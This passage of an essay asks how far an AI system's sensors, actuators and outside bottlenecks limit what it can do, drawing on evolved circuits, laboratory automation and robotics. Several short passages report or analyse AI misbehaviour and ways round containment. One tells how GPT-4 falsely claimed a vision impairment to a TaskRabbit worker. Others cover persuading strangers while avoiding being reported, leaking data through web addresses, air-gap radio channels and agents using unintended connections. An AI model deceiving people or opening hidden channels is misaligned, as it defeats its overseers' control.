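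Empowerment is a poor measure of how much damage a system could do, since a system that sends out commands and never learns the results scores zero. Empowerment also counts options without regard to their value. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises it won't seek out a goal that lies somewhere with few options.

Both sensors and actuators limit an agent's empowerment. An agent whose only sensor gives a yes or a no can't have more than 1 bit of empowerment, even with a thousand motors.

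Empowerment is useful for the ceiling argument mainly because it does not depend on the agent's skill. A brilliant agent and a foolish one have the same empowerment if they are on the same square with the same sensors and actuators. They differ in which of the 61 squares they choose to go to, and in whether they can work out what they can reach.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Every step on the grid takes the same time, but outside it some steps take a second and others take a year. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" of very capable AI by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from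 more pilots.

He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system has no body, but it can operate any robot or laboratory instrument that a computer can control. He expects five things to hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
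- Some data don't exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen over time. For example, a clever system might invent a test on cells that replaces a slower one on live animals. He guesses that such AI could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because researchers have to build equipment and repeat experiments a minimum number of times.

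His best evidence is that researchers could have made many past discoveries sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. In that case, researchers were missing an idea. But he picked his examples from discoveries that succeeded, so they don't show how many other projects were delayed by the lack of an instrument or by a slow experiment.

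Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

### The view that change takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also think the outside world determines the pace, but they expect a much slower one. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use them. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work, and they could only learn how by trying.

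Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades. Both improved through a loop of practice, data and better software, but developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe. For research on people, such as drug tests or trials of economic policies, they see "hard limits" on speed, since societies won't and shouldn't allow experiments to multiply freely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that many of the limits on AI's power do and should lie outside the systems.

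Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Amodei's factor of ten is about discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with effects on the economy, which come later. A cure could exist for years before most patients get it. They also disagree about how far intelligence can get around slow experiments, which depends on how much of the work is waiting.

### If 40% of a project is waiting

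Suppose a fraction f of a project is physical waiting that nobody can shorten, and an AI system does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

Amdahl's law in computer engineering describes how the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the overall gain. If waiting takes up 40% of a project and the rest goes ten times as fast, the project takes 46% of its original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Making the rest a hundred times as fast raises the overall gain only to 2.46 times, and with unlimited speed it reaches 1/0.4, or 2.5. A tenfold gain would be possible only if waiting made up no more than a tenth of the original time.

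This explains why estimates differ so much between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and worked out scenarios for how much AI could accelerate science. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the estimated speedup with current technology is about twofold in computational fields and the highest scenario is 16-fold, while laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. On the simple formula, a 16-fold speedup is possible only if fixed waiting takes up no more than about 6% of the original time, which is plausible for a statistician but not for someone who breeds mice.

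The formula limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. A system that is waiting for one culture to grow can plan the next fifty, though it needs fifty incubators to grow them all at the same time.

### Reducing the number of experiments

The formula also assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same, but a better planner may need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can compare earlier results with the proposed hypotheses to improve the design of the next experiment.

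Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day because the bacteria need a day to grow. A researcher with one dish who tests the compounds one at a time needs about 500 days on average. A better planner mixes half of the compounds and tests the mixture. If the bacteria die, the active compound is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten days are enough.

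With ten dishes she can finish in one day. She numbers the compounds in binary, as in the experiments on a thousand variables, and assigns one dish to each digit. She puts a compound in a dish if its number has a 1 in that dish's digit. The pattern of dead and living dishes then gives the number of the active compound.

Planning cut the time needed from 500 days to ten, and adding actuators cut it to one. No plan can take less than a day, because the bacteria still have to grow. The example is unusually favourable, since real compounds interfere with each other and several or none of them may be active.

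The 2.5-fold limit applies only if the system speeds up everything else and leaves the experiments unchanged. If a 100-week project includes ten four-week experiments in a row, unlimited thinking speed shortens it to 40 weeks. If good planning also makes six of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes 16 weeks, which is more than six times faster than the original. It is hard to know in advance how many experiments planning can save, because that depends on how much researchers could have inferred from results they already had.

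### More ideas than anyone can test

A survey from September 2026 suggests that bottlenecks of this kind have already appeared. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 American and British scientists how AI had changed their work. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

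In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The average gain is modest, since saving seven hours in a 40-hour week makes a person at most about 1.2 times as productive.

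If AI mostly adds weak ideas, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses shows only that ideas have become easy to produce, and more laboratories wouldn't help much. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says the study didn't measure the quality of the untested ideas, although he suspects many are worth considering.

Checking also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but checking a predicted protein function is itself an experiment, as Gamble notes, because someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

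### Laboratories that an AI system runs

One way to remove the bottleneck is to give AI systems laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 ingredient mixtures, and the best ones cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures, and the work covered only one protein.

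The machines in that laboratory could run thousands of reactions at once, but the model could learn from results only six times. This arrangement suits problems where each test is small and quick. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that automated laboratories are still "fairly limited" in the experiments they can do, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

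Other systems leave all the laboratory work to people. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, found a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist took hours to do the reading, hypothesis-building and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. Robin also proposed the experiments, but researchers carried them out at the usual speed.

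### Ten years for one drug

Drug development has some of the longest waits. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Laboratory tests and small trials followed. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well.

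That makes 10 or 11 years in total, and design took about a seventh of that time. If the AI had designed the drug instantly, the whole process would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

But some of the remaining years are spent raising money, recruiting patients and getting permission, so not all of that time is unavoidable waiting. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many parts of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with better science.

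A better drug can also shorten its own trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to see any effect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. A more intelligent system can therefore reduce this delay by designing better drugs. It can't do much to speed up the trial of a drug against ageing if the only way to see whether the drug works is to wait for people to grow old.

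### What robots can do, and what they have learned from

Robots would give AI systems actuators for much of the work that people still do by hand. In the most ambitious systems, one neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, for example by putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket. The model still made mistakes, and the company presented it as a step towards working in unfamiliar places, not as a demonstration of new or delicate skills.

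The model's training included only about 400 hours of a mobile robot doing household work, in around 100 homes. Nearly all of its training examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. So a robot can learn from text and pictures that dirty plates go in the sink, for example, and needs its own experience mainly to learn how to grip them.

Another company, Generalist, said in November 2025 that it had a larger collection, with 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is about 31 years of continuous activity, compared with the 50,000 years or more it would take to read the largest language models' training text. The comparison is rough, because an hour of movement and an hour of reading don't teach the same amount. Still, it shows one disadvantage for robot developers. People wrote text for their own reasons over centuries,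 but nobody was recording the forces in their fingers during that time.

For many household tasks, a shortage of training data limits robots more than their motors do. Developers often collect this data by having a person control the robot remotely. If the person succeeds at a task that the trained model fails at, the arms and cameras must be good enough, and the limit is what the model has learned. A better model can therefore do more with the same actuators. Tasks that the human operator also fails at, such as threading a needle with a gripper that is too thick, require a better hand.

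Developers will need time to show that even a very good model is reliable. A robot that drops one plate in a thousand may be acceptable in a kitchen, but a car that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand trips is not. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars suggests that developers of other robots that work near people will also have to expand their use in small steps.

### People as actuators

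A system can act on the physical world without its own actuators if it can get people to act for it. In Amodei's picture of AI-driven biology, a system might tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. Most chief executives also affect the physical world mainly by sending messages.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and wrote to customers, while people from the company Andon Labs filled the shelves for a fee. The shop lost money, and the physical work contributed little to the loss. Claude sold some items for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. The model was old by the standards of late 2026, but the case shows that a system can have adequate means of acting and still use them badly.

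Relying on people slows a system down. Suppose a system takes one minute to study a result and write the next instruction, and a technician takes four hours to carry it out. Thinking takes up about 0.4% of each round, so making it a hundred times faster saves less than a minute per round. Hiring more technicians helps only with work that can be done in parallel.

Relying on people to carry out instructions also makes a system less reliable. If each of ten instructions has a 95% chance of being followed correctly, all ten go right only about 60% of the time. If a second person checks each step and catches four errors in five, all ten go right about 90% of the time, but the work takes longer and costs more. The system also needs someone to report back, or it can't tell what happened, like the agent that can push the box but can't see it.

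Unlike an employee, who has a reason to follow instructions, a stranger first has to be persuaded. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep computer programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model could reach the worker only because a researcher carried out its web commands.

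Persuasion is more reliable when a system needs only one of many people to agree. If each stranger has an independent 1% chance of agreeing to a request, a system that asks 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one yes. A job that needs ten particular people to agree is far harder. So is one that has to stay secret, because nearly 300 people will have refused the request and any of them can report it.

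## How systems gain, build or repurpose channels

Most machines have only the connections their designers gave them, and people who argue that these connections limit a system's intelligence usually assume this. But a few experimental devices have developed sensors that nobody specified, and current AI systems gain connections far more easily, often because somebody changes a setting. A system can also gain an actuator by persuading a stranger to help it.

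### New words and new letters

Peter Cariani (1998) sorted devices by which of their parts can change with experience. In a fixed device, such as most production-line robots, the same sensor reading always leads to the same action. A learning device keeps its sensors and actuators but changes which action follows each reading. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues) mentions a small robot that learned to judge from an object's size whether its gripper could lift it. A third kind of device, the rarest, makes new sensors or actuators for itself.

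Cariani uses the term "primitives" for the basic distinctions a device can sense and the basic actions it can take. Bird and colleagues compare primitives to letters. A device that learns can combine letters into new words, but only a device that builds a new sensor or actuator adds a letter. According to Soler-Adillon and Penny's *Self-organization and novelty*, Cariani calls forming new words "combinatoric emergence" and adding letters "creative emergence".

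A fixed set of sensors can still produce a great many different readings. One common research robot has sixteen light and infrared sensors, each with 1,024 levels (10 bits), which together allow 2¹⁶⁰ combined readings. But the robot has no microphone, and none of its sensors was designed to tell a loud room from a quiet one.

If the features a designer chose don't contain the information a task needs, Cariani writes, no computation on those features can fix the problem. This is the data processing inequality again. The effect of adding a second sensor reading Y₂ to an existing reading Y₁ is

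$$I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = I(X;Y_1) + I(X;Y_2 \mid Y_1)$$

The last term is the information the new reading adds about X when the old one is already known. It can be zero but not negative, so Cariani overstates when he says that another independent feature always adds information for a classification. Suppose half the coins in a bag are steel fakes with the same size and weight as the real copper ones. A ruler and a scale together provide 0 bits about whether a coin is fake. A magnet provides the full 1 bit, and a thermometer then adds nothing.

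### The clicks of a Geiger counter

A system can also detect new things through its existing sensors if a device converts them into signals those sensors can pick up. People can't feel radiation, for example, but they can hear a Geiger counter click. Cariani calls such a device a prosthesis, because it gives an existing sensation a new meaning without changing the ear. However, someone listening for clicks has less attention left for other sounds.

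Experiments, such as switching on the factory pump by hand, are another way to learn more through the same sensors. Cariani calls this active measurement.

Language models fit this classification awkwardly. Engineers fix a model's list of tokens before training, so its alphabet is almost literally closed. By Cariani's standard the model is a learning device, though in most products its weights stop changing once training ends. But if other software turns a Geiger counter's output into text, the model can receive radiation readings through its existing tokens.

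### A dish that grew an ear

Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), made the best-known machine that built its own sensor, but it is poorly documented. In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo describe the apparatus as a dish of dissolved ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, with small platinum electrodes in it and a power source that supplied only a limited current.

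Where the current was strongest, iron came out of the solution and formed a thread between electrodes. The thread conducted better than the liquid, so it carried more current and kept growing. Threads that carried no current dissolved. Because the total current was limited, more current through one thread left less for the others, and over time the threads formed a stable network.

The network had a simple kind of memory. When Pask changed the distribution of current, a new network slowly formed, but if he then restored the original distribution, the old network tended to grow back. It also repaired damage. When Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut a piece out of a thread, the gap moved along the thread from one electrode to the other and disappeared.

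To train the dish, they connected one or more electrodes to an output device that showed the network's response, and supplied more current when the network responded as they wanted. More current allowed more growth, but the experimenters didn't specify which threads should grow or what the threads should respond to. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetism all affect the threads, so any of these could become an input if the network received more current for responding to it.

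Beer remembered a night in 1956 or 1957 when they lowered a microphone from a window into Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask, who was watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear." Pask later reported training a dish to tell a 50 hertz (cycles per second) tone from a 100 hertz one, which Bird and colleagues say took about half a day. He also reported growing one dish that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

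The surviving evidence is weak. Beer published his recollection in 2001, more than forty years later, and couldn't remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo say that clear information about the experiments is lacking, and they know of no independent replication.

It is also unclear how the traffic noise got from the microphone to the dish. If it arrived as an electrical signal, the microphone detected the sound and the dish only learned to respond to a current. The two tones also match the hum of British mains equipment, at 50 and 100 hertz. A little hum leaking into the wiring might have affected the threads without any sound reaching them, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to rule this out.

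### A radio that nobody designed

A better-documented case happened by accident. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, that would run at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a part that stores charge, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he tried to do without one. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches and had a genetic algorithm decide which switches to close.

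A genetic algorithm starts with random designs, tests them, and makes the next generation by recombining the better ones with small random changes. Here the computer set up each design as a real circuit in less than a millisecond and measured its output. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so at first there was nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

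Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Nobody could explain exactly how these circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without being oscillators, by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory. Their output was weak and its frequency was unstable, but it was steady enough during the 2 milliseconds (about 50 cycles at the target frequency) when the computer sampled it.

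The metal tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch whose resistance, at least 100 million ohms, was high enough for even a very faint signal to register. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near. An editing error in the paper by Bird and colleagues credited the aerial to the experimenters, and the journal printed a correction attributing it to the circuits.

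Nobody had intended the circuits to take input from the outside world, since an oscillator is supposed to generate its own signal. Calling them "radios" overstates what they did, because they picked up interference rather than messages. The only benefit was a high score on the oscillator task, which they had failed because they did not generate the signal themselves.

It is also debatable whether the circuits gained a new letter, because transistors and metal tracks always respond to radio waves. Soler-Adillon and Penny explain that Cariani judges novelty relative to a model. An observer models a device by writing down its possible states and how they change, then counts a behaviour as new if the model couldn't have predicted it. The radio passes this test if the observer's model of the board leaves out the aerial, as any ordinary circuit diagram would.

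### What a simulation would have left out

Bird and Layzell argue that a sensor like this is practically impossible to produce in simulation. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each part, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant because the simulation would otherwise take far too long to run. A simulation of Layzell's board would have included the transistors and switches but not the computers elsewhere in the room.

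In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because it had become part of the circuit. When he added a resistance to a simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. So a simulator can reproduce such an effect once somebody knows about it, but is unlikely to reveal it.

This sensitivity also makes the circuits unreliable when their surroundings change. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They ran again, with the iron on or off, after the computer reset their switches, but only if it did so in the original order. A circuit that depends on radio waves from particular computers would presumably fail in a room without them.

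Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms that can be narrow specialists because their environment hardly changes. Testing every design in several rooms, with several sets of transistors, would probably produce more robust circuits. But it would also eliminate designs that, like the radio, exploit an odd feature of one room.

Few people have taken this work further. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, attributes this to the difficulty of making sensor hardware that can physically change. Most research on evolving sensors instead lets a program choose the number, type and position of ready-made sensors. In one such study, the evolved robots used fewer sensors than were available, although nothing penalised them for using more.

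Braccini proposes adding very general sensors to an existing robot, with software that learns to translate their signals into inputs the robot already accepts. A robot with only light sensors would receive the translated signals as light. A Geiger counter similarly turns radiation into clicks, but its translation is built in rather than learned. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

### Hearing with a camera

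Evolution often makes new senses out of old parts. The bones of the human middle ear descend from jaw bones, which descend from the gill supports of fish. Van Dijk and Polani's *Informational drives for sensor evolution* mentions bats, which use hearing for much of what other animals do with sight.

Software can repurpose a sensor without changing the hardware. In *The Visual Microphone* (2014), Davis and colleagues filmed a crisp packet through soundproof glass while someone spoke near it. Sound made the packet vibrate by much less than the width of a pixel, but the movement affected many pixels at once, so a program could combine them to recover intelligible speech. Recovering speech this clearly took a high-speed camera, but an ordinary one also recovered some sound because it reads the rows of each frame one after another, so each row shows a slightly later moment.

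The video already contained information about the sound, so the program added no information about the room. But anyone who listed the system's sensors as "camera, no microphone" would have concluded that it couldn't detect sound. Sensor names describe what the makers intended the sensors to measure, and the signals can contain much more.

Outputs can surprise people in the same way. In *AirHopper* (2014), Guri and colleagues made a computer with no network connection send data by radio. Their program varied the signal in the computer's video cable so that the cable acted as a transmitter, and a mobile phone up to seven metres away received it. The link carried at most 60 bytes a second, or a 2,000-character page in just over half a minute. The phone needed special software to decode the signal, so someone had to prepare both devices before the channel could work.

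### Instruments that programs have designed

Programs have also designed sensors and aerials for people to build. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with aerials that a genetic algorithm had designed, each shaped like a bent paper clip. In laboratory tests, a pair of them was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones.

*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a more ambitious example, a program that designs gravitational wave detectors. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors use lasers and mirrors kilometres apart to measure changes in distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. The program started with large arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other standard parts, simulated what each arrangement could detect, and adjusted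 the parts to improve detection.

Some of the resulting designs did better than the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. They could increase the volume of space where such events can be observed by up to 50 times. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, detectors could observe events up to about 3.7 times as far away. These figures come from simulations, and a real detector of this kind takes many years to build.

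The aerials and the detectors show a limit to Bird and Layzell's argument. The programs that designed them worked in simulation with parts that people had specified, so in Cariani's terms they only formed new words. Yet a detector built to one of these designs could register events that no existing instrument can. A simulator is good enough for designing sensors that rely on well-understood physics. Bird and Layzell's argument is stronger for effects that nobody has thought to simulate.

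People, rather than either program, decided that a better instrument was needed, and people have to build the result and connect something to it.

### One model, several sets of connections

AI systems built on language models usually gain channels more simply. Someone connects a tool, such as the chat assistant's web search, and describes it to the model in words. The model doesn't have to change, so developers can test the same model with different connections.

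| Model and test | Without the addition | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, repairing software (2024) | 11.0% | 18.0% with a custom interface |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 37.5% | 45.8% with search and code |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 23.9% | 44.9% with tools |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 70.3% | 100% with an adapted set-up |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. In November 2025, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported results for their models, Gemini and Kimi. Both companies have since released newer models. Kimi scored well below Gemini without tools but almost matched it when both had them. The comparison is rough because Kimi answered only the questions without pictures and the two companies supplied different tools. Search may also turn up discussions of the exam questions.

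Search brings in facts the model doesn't have, while running code mainly helps it work through problems more reliably. On a 2025 math competition for American school students, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% when it could run code. The answers followed from the questions, so a lack of information about the world can't explain the 5% it missed without tools.

The software-repair result is the most informative because the researchers tested the parts of the interface separately. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real bugs in published programs. The model could already read, search and change every file with an ordinary command line, so the custom interface gave it no new access. The interface showed 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits with syntax errors.

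The model performed worse when it was shown more information at once. Its success rate fell from 18.0% to 12.7% when the interface displayed whole files instead of 100 lines. With a search tool that showed results one by one, the rate fell to 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% the model achieved with no special search tool. The model tended to page through every result and run out of room for the rest of the task.

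ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the unstated rules of simple games by playing them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could finish every game, but it scored almost 30 points lower on the standard set-up than on an adapted one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified both scores, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A wider channel may not account for the whole gain, because an adapted set-up can change how a model sees the game, what it keeps from earlier moves and how it issues commands, and any of these might contribute.

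Adding a tool has also become easier. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting AI systems to tools and data, and other large developers adopted it the following year. Connecting 10 assistants to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software without a shared format, but takes about 1,010 with one, because each assistant and each tool needs only its own adapter.

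But a tool can't do everything a built-in sensor can. If each call takes two seconds, a model can read a thermometer or order a part, but it can't balance a broom on a robot's hand. It could write a small program to balance it, if somebody lets the program run on the robot.

### Who decides what a system can reach

People deliberately withhold many of the channels that AI systems lack. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.

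Such a rule limits what a model can find out and affect, as switching off the chat assistant's web search does, but it needn't make the model worse at reasoning. A developer can still let the model practise on saved copies of web pages, though these can't show how a live site would respond to an order or a message. After release, the company or its customers may connect the model to the web within minutes.

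Partial access is hard to arrange. Permission to read web pages, for example, gives a system an actuator as well as a sensor, because the system has to send a page's address to read it, and the site's owner can see that address. An address of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, can carry 6,000 bits out. Developers who want to stop this have to restrict which addresses the system can request, or give it pages that somebody has already downloaded.

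In 2026, AI agents repeatedly used connections that their operators had not intended them to use, as ARIA's agents did on a small scale when they read the logs of earlier attempts. These agents mostly found routes that someone had left open, which takes much less ingenuity than evolving an aerial. Layzell's circuits are still a useful warning to anyone listing a system's channels, because he would not have listed radio as an input to the oscillator.

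### What remains if channels can be added

According to the ceiling argument, only new connections can raise a system's ceiling. If these take a few minutes to add, we can infer little from this about what the system will be able to do next week. The limit matters much more when the system's next sensor is a detector several kilometres long, which takes far longer to build.

A system also needs some channels before it can get others. If it can exchange text with one cooperative person, it can ask for a thermometer, a search engine or contact with a second person. It can't ask for anything if no one and nothing responds to its output, however well it understands what it lacks. The first outgoing channel therefore makes far more difference than most later ones, even if it carries only a few words a minute.

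Someone also has to notice that a sensor is missing and judge whether it is worth having. Suppose a player wins £1 for each correct guess about a fair coin. She wins an average of 50p a toss without a sensor, and 90p with one that is right 90% of the time. If the sensor costs £20, the extra 40p a toss covers its price after 50 tosses. A system could make this calculation as easily as a person, but only for a sensor whose accuracy it can estimate. Nobody could have made it for the tracks on Layzell's circuit board, because nobody knew they could serve as an aerial.

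Some channels can no longer be built because the events they would have recorded are over. A new microphone in Baker Street could record current traffic, but no instrument can now measure what reached Pask's dish on the night he said it was growing an ear.

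## Whether intelligence itself depends on a body and an environment

On the strongest reading of the ceiling argument, a system without a body, or without the right surroundings to develop in, could not become generally intelligent, whatever data people gave it. Connecting a microphone or a search engine would not be enough. Premise 4 would then be true because the ability to reason and learn itself depends on living in a world.

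People who think intelligence depends on a body and an environment disagree about what an AI system without them would lack. Candidates include practical skill, a history of sensing and moving, a need to stay alive, and a culture to grow up in. Nearly all their evidence comes from humans and other animals, so they have to show that how those minds arose tells us what any mind would need.

### Skills that nobody can write down

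In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI programs of his day, which applied explicit rules to stored facts. A rule doesn't specify when to apply it, and a second rule that did so would need a third. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress through know-how, a practised sense of what matters in a situation, which they get by having a body and needs and living in a world.

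A person asked for something to use as a hammer will offer a stone rather than a toothbrush of the same colour as a hammer. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a program needs some way to tell which similarities matter. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) explain in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that, for Dreyfus, an agent's goals and needs determine which similarities matter.

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland renewed the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He wrote that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. He relied partly on Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

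Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers towards that side, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the curve must be four times as sharp. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. But a computer can apply the rule many times a second, so a machine may be able to perform a skill that people can't learn from a description.

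Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks avoid the regress he described because nobody has to write the rules. In a 1992 edition of the book, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Language models are strong evidence against this. They have no bodily needs and have never used a hammer, yet they can usually identify what a person who needs a hammer would accept instead. Human bodies still contributed indirectly, through the experience of the people who wrote the training text.

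### Robots first, reasoning later

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that engineers should work on sensing and moving before language and reasoning. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Sensing and moving took nearly all of that time to evolve, so Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense its environment and move around in it.

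His robots had no central model of their surroundings. Each had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, and the layers ran at the same time. Genghis, a six-legged robot, could walk over rough ground and follow people. Herbert wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drink cans.

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how the robot Herbert coordinated its driving and reaching. One behaviour used a laser to find a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and used their stopping as the signal to start reaching.

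From 1993, Brooks's group also built Cog, a humanoid upper body meant to learn through interaction, somewhat as an infant does. It learned to reach towards things it saw, but remained far less intelligent than a child. Because the computers of the time were so weak, this result is weak evidence about whether the approach can work.

AI has since developed in roughly the opposite order to the one Brooks recommended. Systems with no body learned to converse, write software and prove theorems while robots were still learning to tidy kitchens. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* adapts Brooks's title to argue that language models are still not truly intelligent, and calls them sophisticated "calculators" for words. Brooks did predict that fluent machines would lack something, but he also expected sensing and acting to come first and reasoning to follow easily, which did not happen.

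He was right that sensing and moving are hard, but wrong to infer from when each ability evolved that reasoning depends on them. Evolution may have produced reasoning late because few animals gained much from it. Language models learn from people who could already sense and act, so his order, with sensing and acting before reasoning, may still hold for the history of intelligence as a whole. That is no reason to build each new system in the same order.

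### Perception as something an animal does

A related school, enactivism, holds that perceiving is a skilled activity. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Rafiee and Sutton explain that on this view, seeing consists largely of mastering how movement changes what reaches the eyes. For example, when the eyes turn left, objects shift right in the field of view. People similarly discover a texture by moving their fingers across it, because the vibrations depend on the movement's speed and direction.

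Enactivists also emphasise that an organism must keep itself alive. Food, heat and danger matter to a bacterium because they affect whether it survives, so its actions can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A program that labels photographs has no such standard, because people supply the correct answers. Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning comes closer, because the agent gathers its own experience and judges its actions by their results, but a designer still chooses the reward.

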